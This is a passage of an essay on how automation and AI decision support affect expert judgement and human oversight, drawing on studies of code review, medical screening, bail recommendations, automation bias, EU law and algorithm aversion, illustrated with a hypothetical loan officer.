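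Bovens and Zouridis don't entirely regret the shift from front-line officials to software, because it keeps officials' personal opinions out of decisions. But they worry that legislatures and courts, after a century of learning to control front-line officials, have few ways to control software designers. They limit their claim to large agencies that decide thousands of routine legal cases, and make no prediction about teaching, nursing or policing. Laws written as if-then rules are easy to turn into software, but laws that only list the interests to weigh are not.

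Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. But research only partly supports the idea that discretion moved away from front-line officials. Some inspectors found ways to keep theirs despite the software. Jorna and Wagenaar, whose work Zouridis and colleagues describe, found that front-line discretion had become hidden, because officials could still interpret the facts before entering them. The German loan consultants who changed one year of residence to two did something similar.

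### Where software developers' time went

Software development is the best place to see what people do with the time AI saves, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record much of their work.

Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, studied open-source developers who got access to GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used coding assistants, which suggested a few lines of code at a time. The developers spent a larger share of their effort on coding and a smaller share on managing projects, especially those with less ability. They also worked more independently and, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Beyond Productivity*, explored more projects "that were unfamiliar to them". If a developer's judgement lies in coding, this suggests that automation leaves more room for it. But project management, which they did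 less of, also takes judgement, such as deciding which of other people's contributions a project needs.

Office workers given generative AI mainly changed the work they could change alone, and work that required coordination with colleagues changed less. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), an experiment with more than 6,000 people, regular users of Microsoft's Copilot cut their time on email by 31%, from 11.7 hours a week. The average saving among everyone who got access was 1.3 hours a week.

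*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reports that 82% of surveyed developers said they spent less time writing code with an assistant, while only 2% said they spent more. Of the six activities covered, only reviewing code took more time on average. These results rely on developers' impressions of their own time. Few individuals reported both less writing and more reviewing between the survey's two rounds, partly because most had already cut their writing time by the first.

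Developers also use AI agents to take on work they would not otherwise have done. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), engineers describe using them for unfamiliar code and for jobs they had been putting off. About half (51%) said agents had reduced their mental load, and 31% said agents had increased it. The amount of time people saved was almost unrelated to how tired they felt. One wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired".

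### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged. (A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.) The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

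The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The researchers could attribute only an increase of about 1.5 times to AI, based on comparing developers who had started using it with colleagues who hadn't in the same month. The changes also got larger, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

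Review didn't keep up. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, and the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

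| Type of review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

By this estimate, the number of careful reviews by the company's developers rose from 39 to 65, mostly because more of them were reviewing. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Each person put about as much judgement into reviewing as before, but the company spread that judgement over three times as much code.

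A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since good code may need no comment. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, and AI-written changes didn't lead to more bug fixes in the following two weeks. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but He and colleagues point out that these measures miss problems that take longer to appear, such as code that nobody can maintain. Their results also come from one company that was keen on AI and gave its developers unlimited use of it.

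The company had chosen a target that counted changes, so developers who saved an hour had a much stronger reason to spend it on another pull request of their own than on reviewing a colleague's difficult one. A target for how thoroughly people reviewed code might have led them to spend the hour on review instead, though nobody has tested that.

Open-source projects show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 collections of AI-related code on GitHub, where developers share code. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that showed signs of it. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors running fleets of agents,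 the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

Reviewers have responded by using AI to review as well. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. A quarter used it to choose which parts of a change to look at, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. Deciding what deserves attention is one of the main uses of an expert's judgement, as it was for the restaurant inspectors who kept to their own lists, and some developers have started to use AI to help make that decision.

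### Radiologists and endoscopists

Breast screening shows that an organisation can use the time saved by automation for difficult cases. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In one arm, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal. In the other, AI sorted the images by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

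Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual method, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown 44% less reading work. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, but this could be due to chance. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show how much of the gain came from closer attention to high-risk images and how much from the AI's marks.

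It also didn't test how well the radiologists would read without AI afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did test this for colonoscopy in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared only colonoscopies that doctors did without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

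A fall of 6 points is large, and the doctors were experienced, so this is the most direct sign so far that experts can lose a skill to AI. But the study was observational. Once the centres had AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to the date of the examination. The fall, however, was measured between the months before and after AI was introduced, so other changes over that time could have contributed. For example, the centres were doing more colonoscopies by then, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Three months is also a very short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, which is another reason to suspect that something else contributed. With only 19 doctors and one kind of procedure, the study makes deskilling plausible but doesn't establish how common it is.

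### How juniors learn when the simple work disappears

Automation may prevent new doctors from acquiring the skills that experienced doctors risk losing. Bainbridge already had this worry about plant operators. She wrote that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would never acquire.

Many people become experts by doing simple tasks first, but the models used to argue for automation mostly leave this out. In Autor and Thompson's model, each worker has a fixed amount of expertise, and removing simple tasks only changes who qualifies for the job. If a bank's software handles every ordinary loan, a trainee's first file may be an unusual one like the baker's, and she will have no earlier files to compare it with.

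Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. In a quiz about the library afterwards, those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50%, while those without one averaged 67%. The assistant didn't make developers significantly faster on average. But those who asked it to explain things or asked about the concepts learned more than those who just let it write the code. The experiment took one short session, so it can't show whether the assistant's users would catch up over months of work.

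The ability to check AI's work seems to depend on experience that juniors lack. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, cited by He and colleagues, found that experienced developers were better at evaluating and debugging AI output, and that access to AI widened the gap. Juniors also learn from senior colleagues' review comments, which explain what is wrong with their code. At the company that doubled its output, junior and senior developers both produced more pull requests after adopting AI, but people left written comments on a smaller share of the company's pull requests. Output figures can't show whether those juniors will be good reviewers in five years.

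### Whether judgement stays a human advantage

All these arguments matter less if machines also become better than people at the difficult cases. In forecasting, they have nearly caught up. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

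Forecasting a war or an election is prediction by the economists' definition, because a forecaster estimates how likely an event is and doesn't have to say how much it matters. It still looks like judgement in the ordinary sense, since no rule settles it.

Choosing between research proposals is closer to what the economists mean. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave AI models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November on three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

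The two results suggest that models are now about as good as experts at predicting what will happen but still worse at judging what is worth doing. The evidence that they are worse at judging is fairly weak. With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The test also treats experts' opinions as the right answer, but the experts agree only 77% of the time and may share some tastes that have little to do with good research, so a model could disagree with them and be right.

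Feedback may explain the difference better than any deep divide between prediction and judgement. Forecasting questions get answers within months, so developers can measure a model's mistakes and correct them. Nobody knows for years whether a research proposal was good, and rejected proposals are usually never tried. If so, people will keep their advantage longest where results come slowly or not at all. Experts in those areas also have the fewest chances to find out that their own judgement is bad.

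### Harder cases or more of them

Suppose the loan officer spends 25 hours on 60 files. Forty are easy and take 15 minutes each, and 20 are difficult and take 45 minutes each. If software takes over the easy ones, she gains ten hours, and all her remaining files need judgement.

The bank can leave her with the 20 difficult files and let her spend 75 minutes on each, which would give her time to visit the baker's shop or telephone the hotel. Or it can dismiss two of her colleagues and give her their difficult files as well. She would then have 60 files and 25 minutes for each, little more than half the time she had before the software arrived. Her job description would be the same in both cases, and the bank could truthfully say in either that it had freed its staff for more complex work. The Swedish screening programme resembles the first case, and the software company resembles the second.

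If the software instead took over the difficult files, because officers lost the most money on those, she would be left checking payslips, and the bank could replace her with someone cheaper. The experiment in car lending suggests that some lenders would have good reason to give the software the difficult files, since its advantage there was greatest on risky and complex loans.

The officer has little say in how many files she sees or which ones, because managers set the band of scores for human review. With a band of 630 to 670, she reviews the baker's file because his score is 648. If the managers raised the lower limit to 650, the software would refuse him, and she would never hear about the hotel.

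## Whether a person who signs off is really deciding

Other people choose the band of scores and several other settings for the loan officer, and together these can leave her doing little more than signing. Her control is nominal if she keeps the right to decide but the outcome would be the same whatever she knew or thought about the case. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she then has formal authority without real authority. This usually happens through a series of ordinary choices, none of which takes a right away from her.

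### How the baker's file reaches her signature

Suppose the officer has never met the baker, and his file arrives with 59 others that the software has selected for her. The software has written a one-page summary that gives his score and late payments, but the hotel contract is in an attachment. Three options appear below the summary in this order: decline, offer a smaller loan at a higher rate, or offer the loan he asked for. She can send a prepared refusal letter with one click, but to lend to him she has to write a justification.

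She has six hours for the 60 files, or six minutes each. Reading the contract and telephoning the hotel would take half an hour, the time she has for five other applicants, so she will probably sign off without doing either.

Each of these settings has a sensible purpose. A summary saves reading, and a finished letter saves typing. The bank could also truthfully tell the baker that a person had made the decision. Testing whether the person who signed really decided would mean giving them the same file with the opposite recommendation. If they would have signed that too, the recommendation decided the outcome. Researchers can't rerun a single decision this way, but they can compare many similar cases with and without a recommendation.

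### Bail judges whose predictions stayed the same

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) made such a comparison using about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky. Within 24 hours of a defendant's booking into jail, a court officer telephones a judge, who takes a few minutes to decide whether to require money bail. From March 2011 the officers used a checklist that gave each defendant 0 to 24 points for facts such as a previous failure to appear in court. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges could hear the risk level but not the score.

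In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring did not change. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

Before the law, judges released about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, that rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation.

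Some of this rise may have come from the predictions, because the law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". That leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

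She then estimated how often judges had used the levels before the law. The recommendation is the same for low and moderate risk, so any gap at the line between them shows the effect of the level alone. That gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which implies that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation at 4.6 to 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the line avoided money bail, so this is an increase of 30% to 40%.

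Albright explains the effect by the blame a judge faces for visible mistakes. People can see her error if someone she releases commits a crime, but not if she keeps a harmless person in jail. Suppose money bail would keep a defendant in jail half the time, and she counts jailing him as a penalty of 10 to herself, so the expected penalty is 5. Without money bail, there is a 20% chance of misconduct, for which she would take blame worth 30, so the expected penalty is 6 and she requires bail. If a recommendation to release lets her share the blame and cuts it to 20, the expected penalty falls to 4 and she releases him, even though she still estimates the risk at 20%.

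The data fit this explanation, but they also fit others. The recommendation came from the legislature, so some judges may have followed it because they thought they should respect the law. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason. The study provides stronger evidence that recommendations affect judges' decisions in a way that predictions don't. Releases without money bail rose by about 15 points even among people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low risk.

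This gave whoever set the cut-off a lot of influence. About 90% of defendants scored below 14 points. A legislature that wanted to keep bail as strict as before could have used the same predictions and recommended release only for scores below 4. An elected legislature has a good claim to that influence, but a software supplier that sets a default cut-off for a bank does not.

The judges still had real control. By these figures, they required money bail in roughly half the cases in which the law recommended against it. A recommendation can change many close decisions while still leaving most decisions to the judge.

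The loan officer's incentives all favour refusal. If she lends to the baker against the recommendation and he defaults, the bank has a record of her override, but nobody will ever know if she follows the recommendation and refuses him when he would have repaid.

### Doctors who did not notice a failing AI

A judge may knowingly follow a recommendation because she wants to avoid blame, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect people who sincerely want the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and the most experienced readers' from 82% to 46%.

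Those errors were scattered among correct suggestions. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports a randomised study of whether doctors would notice a system breaking down. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI system they understood to be 96% accurate. The system was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different heartbeat, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

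Participants' accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. This did not help overall, but it showed how accurate people were alone, which stayed about the same throughout. In the last three blocks, participants who had seen the AI's answer were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people who had not yet seen it. Participants had often changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's.

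Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell by about as much. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

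The study calls its participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Experience made no clear difference to the results, though a difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small. Participants had no patient or other clinical information to help them spot errors. Hospital doctors have both, but they are often tired and short of time. The system's reliability always fell in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, and few real faults would make a system wrong every time. The study is good evidence that people can miss a system's serious failure even while looking at its output, but the effect may not be the same size in a hospital.

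People don't always defer to a machine. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists misdiagnosed about a fifth of severe cases of a narrowed heart valve. Their error rate fell only slightly after an AI system pointed them to the right answer in every severe case. They were plainly making their own decisions, but patients would have been better off if the cardiologists had followed the AI more often. A person can really be deciding even when her overrides don't improve the result.

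### Blame without control

If the loan officer signs 60 refusals in an afternoon and some turn out to be unlawful, her name is on all of them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this position in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system often absorbs the blame for its failures in the same way, even when that person had little control over what happened, and that this protects the system and its makers.

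One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while flying by hand. Accounts of the crash focused mainly on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish gives more weight to the automation, which had left them little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in a difficult situation, much as Bainbridge had feared.

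A critic can reply that operators accept a duty when they take the job, and that excusing them would remove a reason to be careful. This is fair if being careful could have made a difference. An officer who has half an hour per file and never opens the attachments deserves blame for missing the hotel contract. An officer who has six minutes per file deserves less blame, and the managers who set her workload deserve more.

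The Kentucky study suggests a different difficulty, which is that a machine can shield people from blame. The newer loan consultants at the German bank also felt safe from mistakes because they could point to the screen. Whether others accept this excuse seems to depend largely on what they think the person was there to do. People understand when a judge follows a statute's recommendation, but a pilot can't blame the autopilot in the same way, because he is in the cockpit to take over from it. The loan officer could face both reactions, since her manager might question any override and a regulator might later ask why she made none.

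In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. His greater concern is that the policies make things worse by giving officials a reason to adopt flawed systems, since a person is supposedly there to catch the errors. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works, and then seek public approval before using it.

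Defenders of oversight can answer that an imperfect check is better than none. The heart-sound study partly supports them, because participants caught many of the failing system's errors. But they would have caught more heart problems without the system. If a hospital would use the AI anyway, adding a doctor helps when it malfunctions. Green's argument is strongest when the hospital uses the AI only because a doctor will be watching, since her presence has then exposed patients to a system that makes her diagnoses worse.

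Another reply is that a person can do more than catch errors. The baker can tell a loan officer about his illness and ask her to look again. That chance is worth having even if she rarely changes the result, but only if she has the time to listen and the power to act on what she hears.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest sharing accountability with hospitals and developers, who can monitor thousands of cases at once. A single doctor may see too few errors in a week to tell a system fault from chance.

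### How the law recognises a human decision

Legislators who want a person to decide have to define what counts as deciding. Article 22, the EU rule behind the SCHUFA ruling, has applied since 2018 and covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It makes exceptions if a contract with the person makes an automated decision necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Because of the word "solely", an organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click to approve each decision. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018, under which human involvement counts only if the person involved has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

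In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU instead asked how heavily lenders relied on the score. As a comment on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court's conclusion therefore rests on a factual finding about what banks did with low scores. The ruling also has a practical benefit for applicants, who are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

A test based on outcomes is harder to evade than one based on who signs, but a lender could still try. If it told staff to approve one low-scoring applicant in ten, chosen more or less at random, a low score would no longer almost always lead to refusal, but nobody would have exercised any judgement.

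The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital law. A draft compromise among the member states in early 2026 appeared to drop the rewrite, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

The EU's AI Act has a more detailed provision on human oversight, which does not apply yet. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

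These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The baker's bank could therefore keep using its present software for years without meeting Article 14.

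Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. Participants in the heart-sound study could override the AI at any time, and a warning about automation bias might not have helped them notice that it was failing. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law for focusing on the makers of AI systems and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the same postponement applies to it.

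It is also unclear how anyone will measure effective oversight. The Act relies on technical standards for such details. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

Some American states instead name the profession that must decide. Under a California law that took effect in January 2025, health insurers may use AI to review requests for care, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified clinician may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An Arizona law, passed in 2025 and effective from July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement.

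The second requirement matters because a doctor can sign a decision after almost no review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 software-flagged claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. Doctors signed the refusals, so the process would already have met a rule that only a doctor may refuse a claim.

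### Signs of real control

An override rate is the easiest thing for a bank or regulator to count, but it can't be interpreted without the system's error rate. Suppose the software gets 5 of every 100 files wrong. One officer reads all 100 files and overrides those five. Another overrides five files at random and catches 0.25 errors on average. Both have an override rate of 5%. A third officer never overrides because she never reads the files, and her record looks the same as that of a careful officer whose software made no mistakes that month.

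A better sign that people are really deciding is whether they override the system more often when it gets worse. By a rough calculation from the heart-sound results, participants' overrides at least doubled as the AI declined, even though few of them noticed the decline. In the first block, the AI was right nine times out of ten and participants were 81% accurate, so they must have overridden it between 9% and 29% of the time. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so the 58% of answers that were correct were all overrides. By this measure, participants had some real control, though too little to protect patients.

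A bank can look for the same response whenever it discovers a fault. If a broken data feed recorded every applicant's income as zero for a week, officers who were reading the files should have overridden many more refusals that week. If their override rate didn't rise, they were probably signing off without reading the files.

Time per case can rule out real control but can't prove it. If the documents take ten minutes to read and an officer signs after one, she hasn't read them. But an experienced officer may need only two minutes for a simple file, and a longer time may include a break.

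The loan officer also needs evidence that could show the software is wrong. If she sees only a summary written by the same software, she can check whether it is consistent, but she can't tell what it left out. A Kentucky judge who heard "moderate" could not tell from that word whether the defendant had 6 points or 13. The loan officer can judge better if she can open the original documents and call the applicant, and the bank can check its logs to see how often she does either.

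For the baker's file, the log might show that she opened the hotel contract, spent twelve minutes on it and then sent the refusal. She may have doubted that the hotel would pay, or she may have been put off by having to justify an approval. The bank can't tell which from the log, but it can see that she had seen the best reason to decide differently.

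## How decision support can be designed around the expert's final say

A bank that leaves the final decision to its loan officer still has to choose what her screen shows, how far she can adjust a score and which applications she reviews. The right choices depend on whether she needs a reason to use good software that she now ignores, or a reason to doubt results that she now accepts without question. A design that corrects one of these habits can easily encourage the other.

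### Getting people to use an imperfect formula

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to rely on an algorithm that performs better than the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term after finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake. Most participants chose the algorithm if they had not seen it perform. Those who had seen its errors were much more likely to choose a person's forecasts, even if they had also seen the algorithm outperform the person.

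Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that this finding is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, though other researchers have often cited it as a finding about how much people use algorithms in general. Any credit score will sometimes be wrong, so every loan officer will eventually see it err. One remedy is to tell loan officers how accurate people and the software each are. In an experiment reported in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2025), such guidance could eliminate the effect of feedback on which forecasts people chose.

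Another remedy is to let people change a model's forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants knew that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% chose it.

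People were more willing to accept a model when they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. In a second experiment with 816 people online, 47% accepted a model they couldn't adjust, compared with 71% when they could move its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5 and 68% when it was 2. People with the 2-percentile limit moved the forecasts by 1.3 percentiles on average.

The right to adjust forecasts also raised the share of people willing to commit to another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, about as much as it raised the share for an algorithm's (from 46% to 69%). This suggests that the right to adjust works more by satisfying a wish for some control, like the one behind the control premium, than by reducing distrust of machines. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) likewise list a desire for agency first among the causes.

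The main result has held up fairly well. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted bicycle rentals. Uptake rose from 51% to 74% when participants could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes. Showing them how the model worked made no significant difference.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) could only partly reproduce the effect. They also distinguished outcome control, the power to change a result, from process control, the power to influence how the algorithm is built. Letting people choose the type of algorithm reduced aversion, but letting them change its inputs did not, and offering both outcome and process control worked no better than offering one. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews research finding that people are often good at avoiding the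 worst model even when they miss the best one, so letting them choose the model may reduce accuracy only slightly.

### How a cap limits the loss

If an officer can move a forecast by at most 2 points, her version can be at most 2 points better or worse than the model's. Suppose a model rates 100 applicants on a scale from 0 to 100. It rates 90 of them exactly right and the other ten 40 points too low, because their files contain something it can't read. The officer spots those ten and knows their correct ratings, but she also moves each of the other 90 ratings by 10 points for no good reason.

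| Design | Average error, 90 ordinary applicants | Average error, 10 unusual applicants | Average error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Free adjustment | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Adjustments capped at 2 points | 2 | 38 | 5.6 |
| Ten free changes, all on unusual applicants | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten free changes, chosen at random | 1 | 36 | 4.5 |

Free adjustment adds 5 points to the average error, while the cap on the size of each change adds only 1.6. But the cap also keeps the expert from using almost everything she knows about the unusual applicants. If the baker is one of them, she can raise his rating by only 2 points when it should go up by 40. Limiting the number of changes instead serves him much better, provided she knows which files to change.

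Letting people make capped changes to a model's forecasts helps mainly because more of them then use the model. In a third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who chose capped adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who chose the model alone (18.2). Those who adjusted freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own forecasts by 24.5. Combining these errors with the share of people who chose the model in the second experiment gives a rough average error of 21.5 percentiles when people must take or leave the model, and 19.8 when they can make capped changes. An employer who could impose the model would do better still, at 18.2.

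People chose their own methods in that experiment, so differences in ability may explain some of the gaps. However, people were randomly offered either the capped or the free option, and those offered the capped one made smaller errors. In an earlier round, people with a cap were also about as satisfied as those with complete freedom.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, show that letting people freely adjust forecasts can make the forecasts less accurate. Their 292 participants, mostly Swiss students, did the same task and chose between forecasts from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. They showed little sign of aversion to the algorithm, choosing it 66% of the time when they couldn't change the forecasts and 7 percentage points more often when they could. But with adjustment, the average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants changed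 64% of the better forecasts but only 60% of the worst quarter, and they made smaller changes to the worst ones. They saw only the facts that the model had used, so they couldn't correct its forecasts with information it lacked.

### Letting experts set the weights

Experts can also influence decisions before the cases arrive, by deciding how much each fact should count. In *The effects of autonomy in mechanical prediction on perceived stakeholder perceptions*, Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) asked 269 people with hiring experience to predict the job performance of 40 applicants from two test scores and an interview rating.

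| Method | Correlation with actual performance |
|---|---|
| Judge each applicant as a whole | 0.16 |
| Adjust a fixed formula's predictions | 0.28 |
| Choose a formula's weights | 0.31 |
| Use a fixed formula | 0.36 |

Both kinds of autonomy led to much better predictions than unaided judgement, but worse predictions than the fixed formula. Participants with some autonomy also expected others to see them as more competent and, by almost a full standard deviation, more in control of the decision.

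Two earlier studies, with 342 students in total, measured how much autonomy people themselves felt. In *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2020), students felt 1.2 to 1.35 standard deviations less autonomy when they imagined a fixed model making the predictions than when they chose the weights, although the fixed model predicted best. *The Autonomy-validity Dilemma in Mechanical Prediction Procedures* reports that people chose slightly better weights when told how well each fact predicts, but this information didn't help them judge applicants as a whole or adjust a model's output.

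Dawes found that almost any sensible weights work well if a formula applies them consistently. But the formula can't account for a fact it leaves out, such as the baker's hotel contract, so the bank would still need a way to override the result. If each officer chose her own weights, the baker's chances would also depend on which officer handled his file. The officers could avoid this by agreeing on one set of weights for the whole bank, though each would then have less control.

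### A limited budget of overrides

In *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026), an agent has a fixed number of overrides for a series of cases that arrive one at a time. For each case she sees how much better her own choice would be than the default. She should override only if this gain is at least as large as the value of saving the override for later:

threshold = V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

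Here τ is the number of cases left, including the present one, and k is the number of overrides left. V is the highest total she can expect to achieve from the remaining cases. With two cases and one override left, the threshold is the average gain from having an override available for the last case.

Suppose the loan officer is in that position and can improve on the default in half of all cases. At one bank, every useful override gains $1,000, so her threshold is $500 and she should use the override at the first opportunity. At another bank, nine out of ten useful overrides gain $200 and the tenth gains $8,200. The average gain and the threshold are the same, but she should not use her override on the $200 cases. She would use it on the first case 50% of the time at the first bank and 5% of the time at the second.

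Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, multiplying every gain by the same amount doesn't change how often the agent should override. That frequency depends on whether the gains are fairly uniform or mostly small with a few very large ones. An override budget is most useful in the second situation, because it makes an expert save her overrides for the cases where they matter most.

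Researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. They inferred a default rule from past assignments and treated departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards whichever service had newly freed places, which is consistent with the model. They also made more overrides on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain that. The researchers did not test a formal budget, so it is unknown whether one would improve decisions.

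A strict budget has two obvious problems. The agent in the model knows what each override would gain, whereas a poor judge of cases would spend her budget on the wrong ones. And if the officer has used up her overrides by the 20th of the month, the baker had better not apply on the 21st. A softer version would let her exceed the budget with a supervisor's approval. Child welfare screeners in one study were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required such approval, according to the summary by Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

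### Who gets which cases

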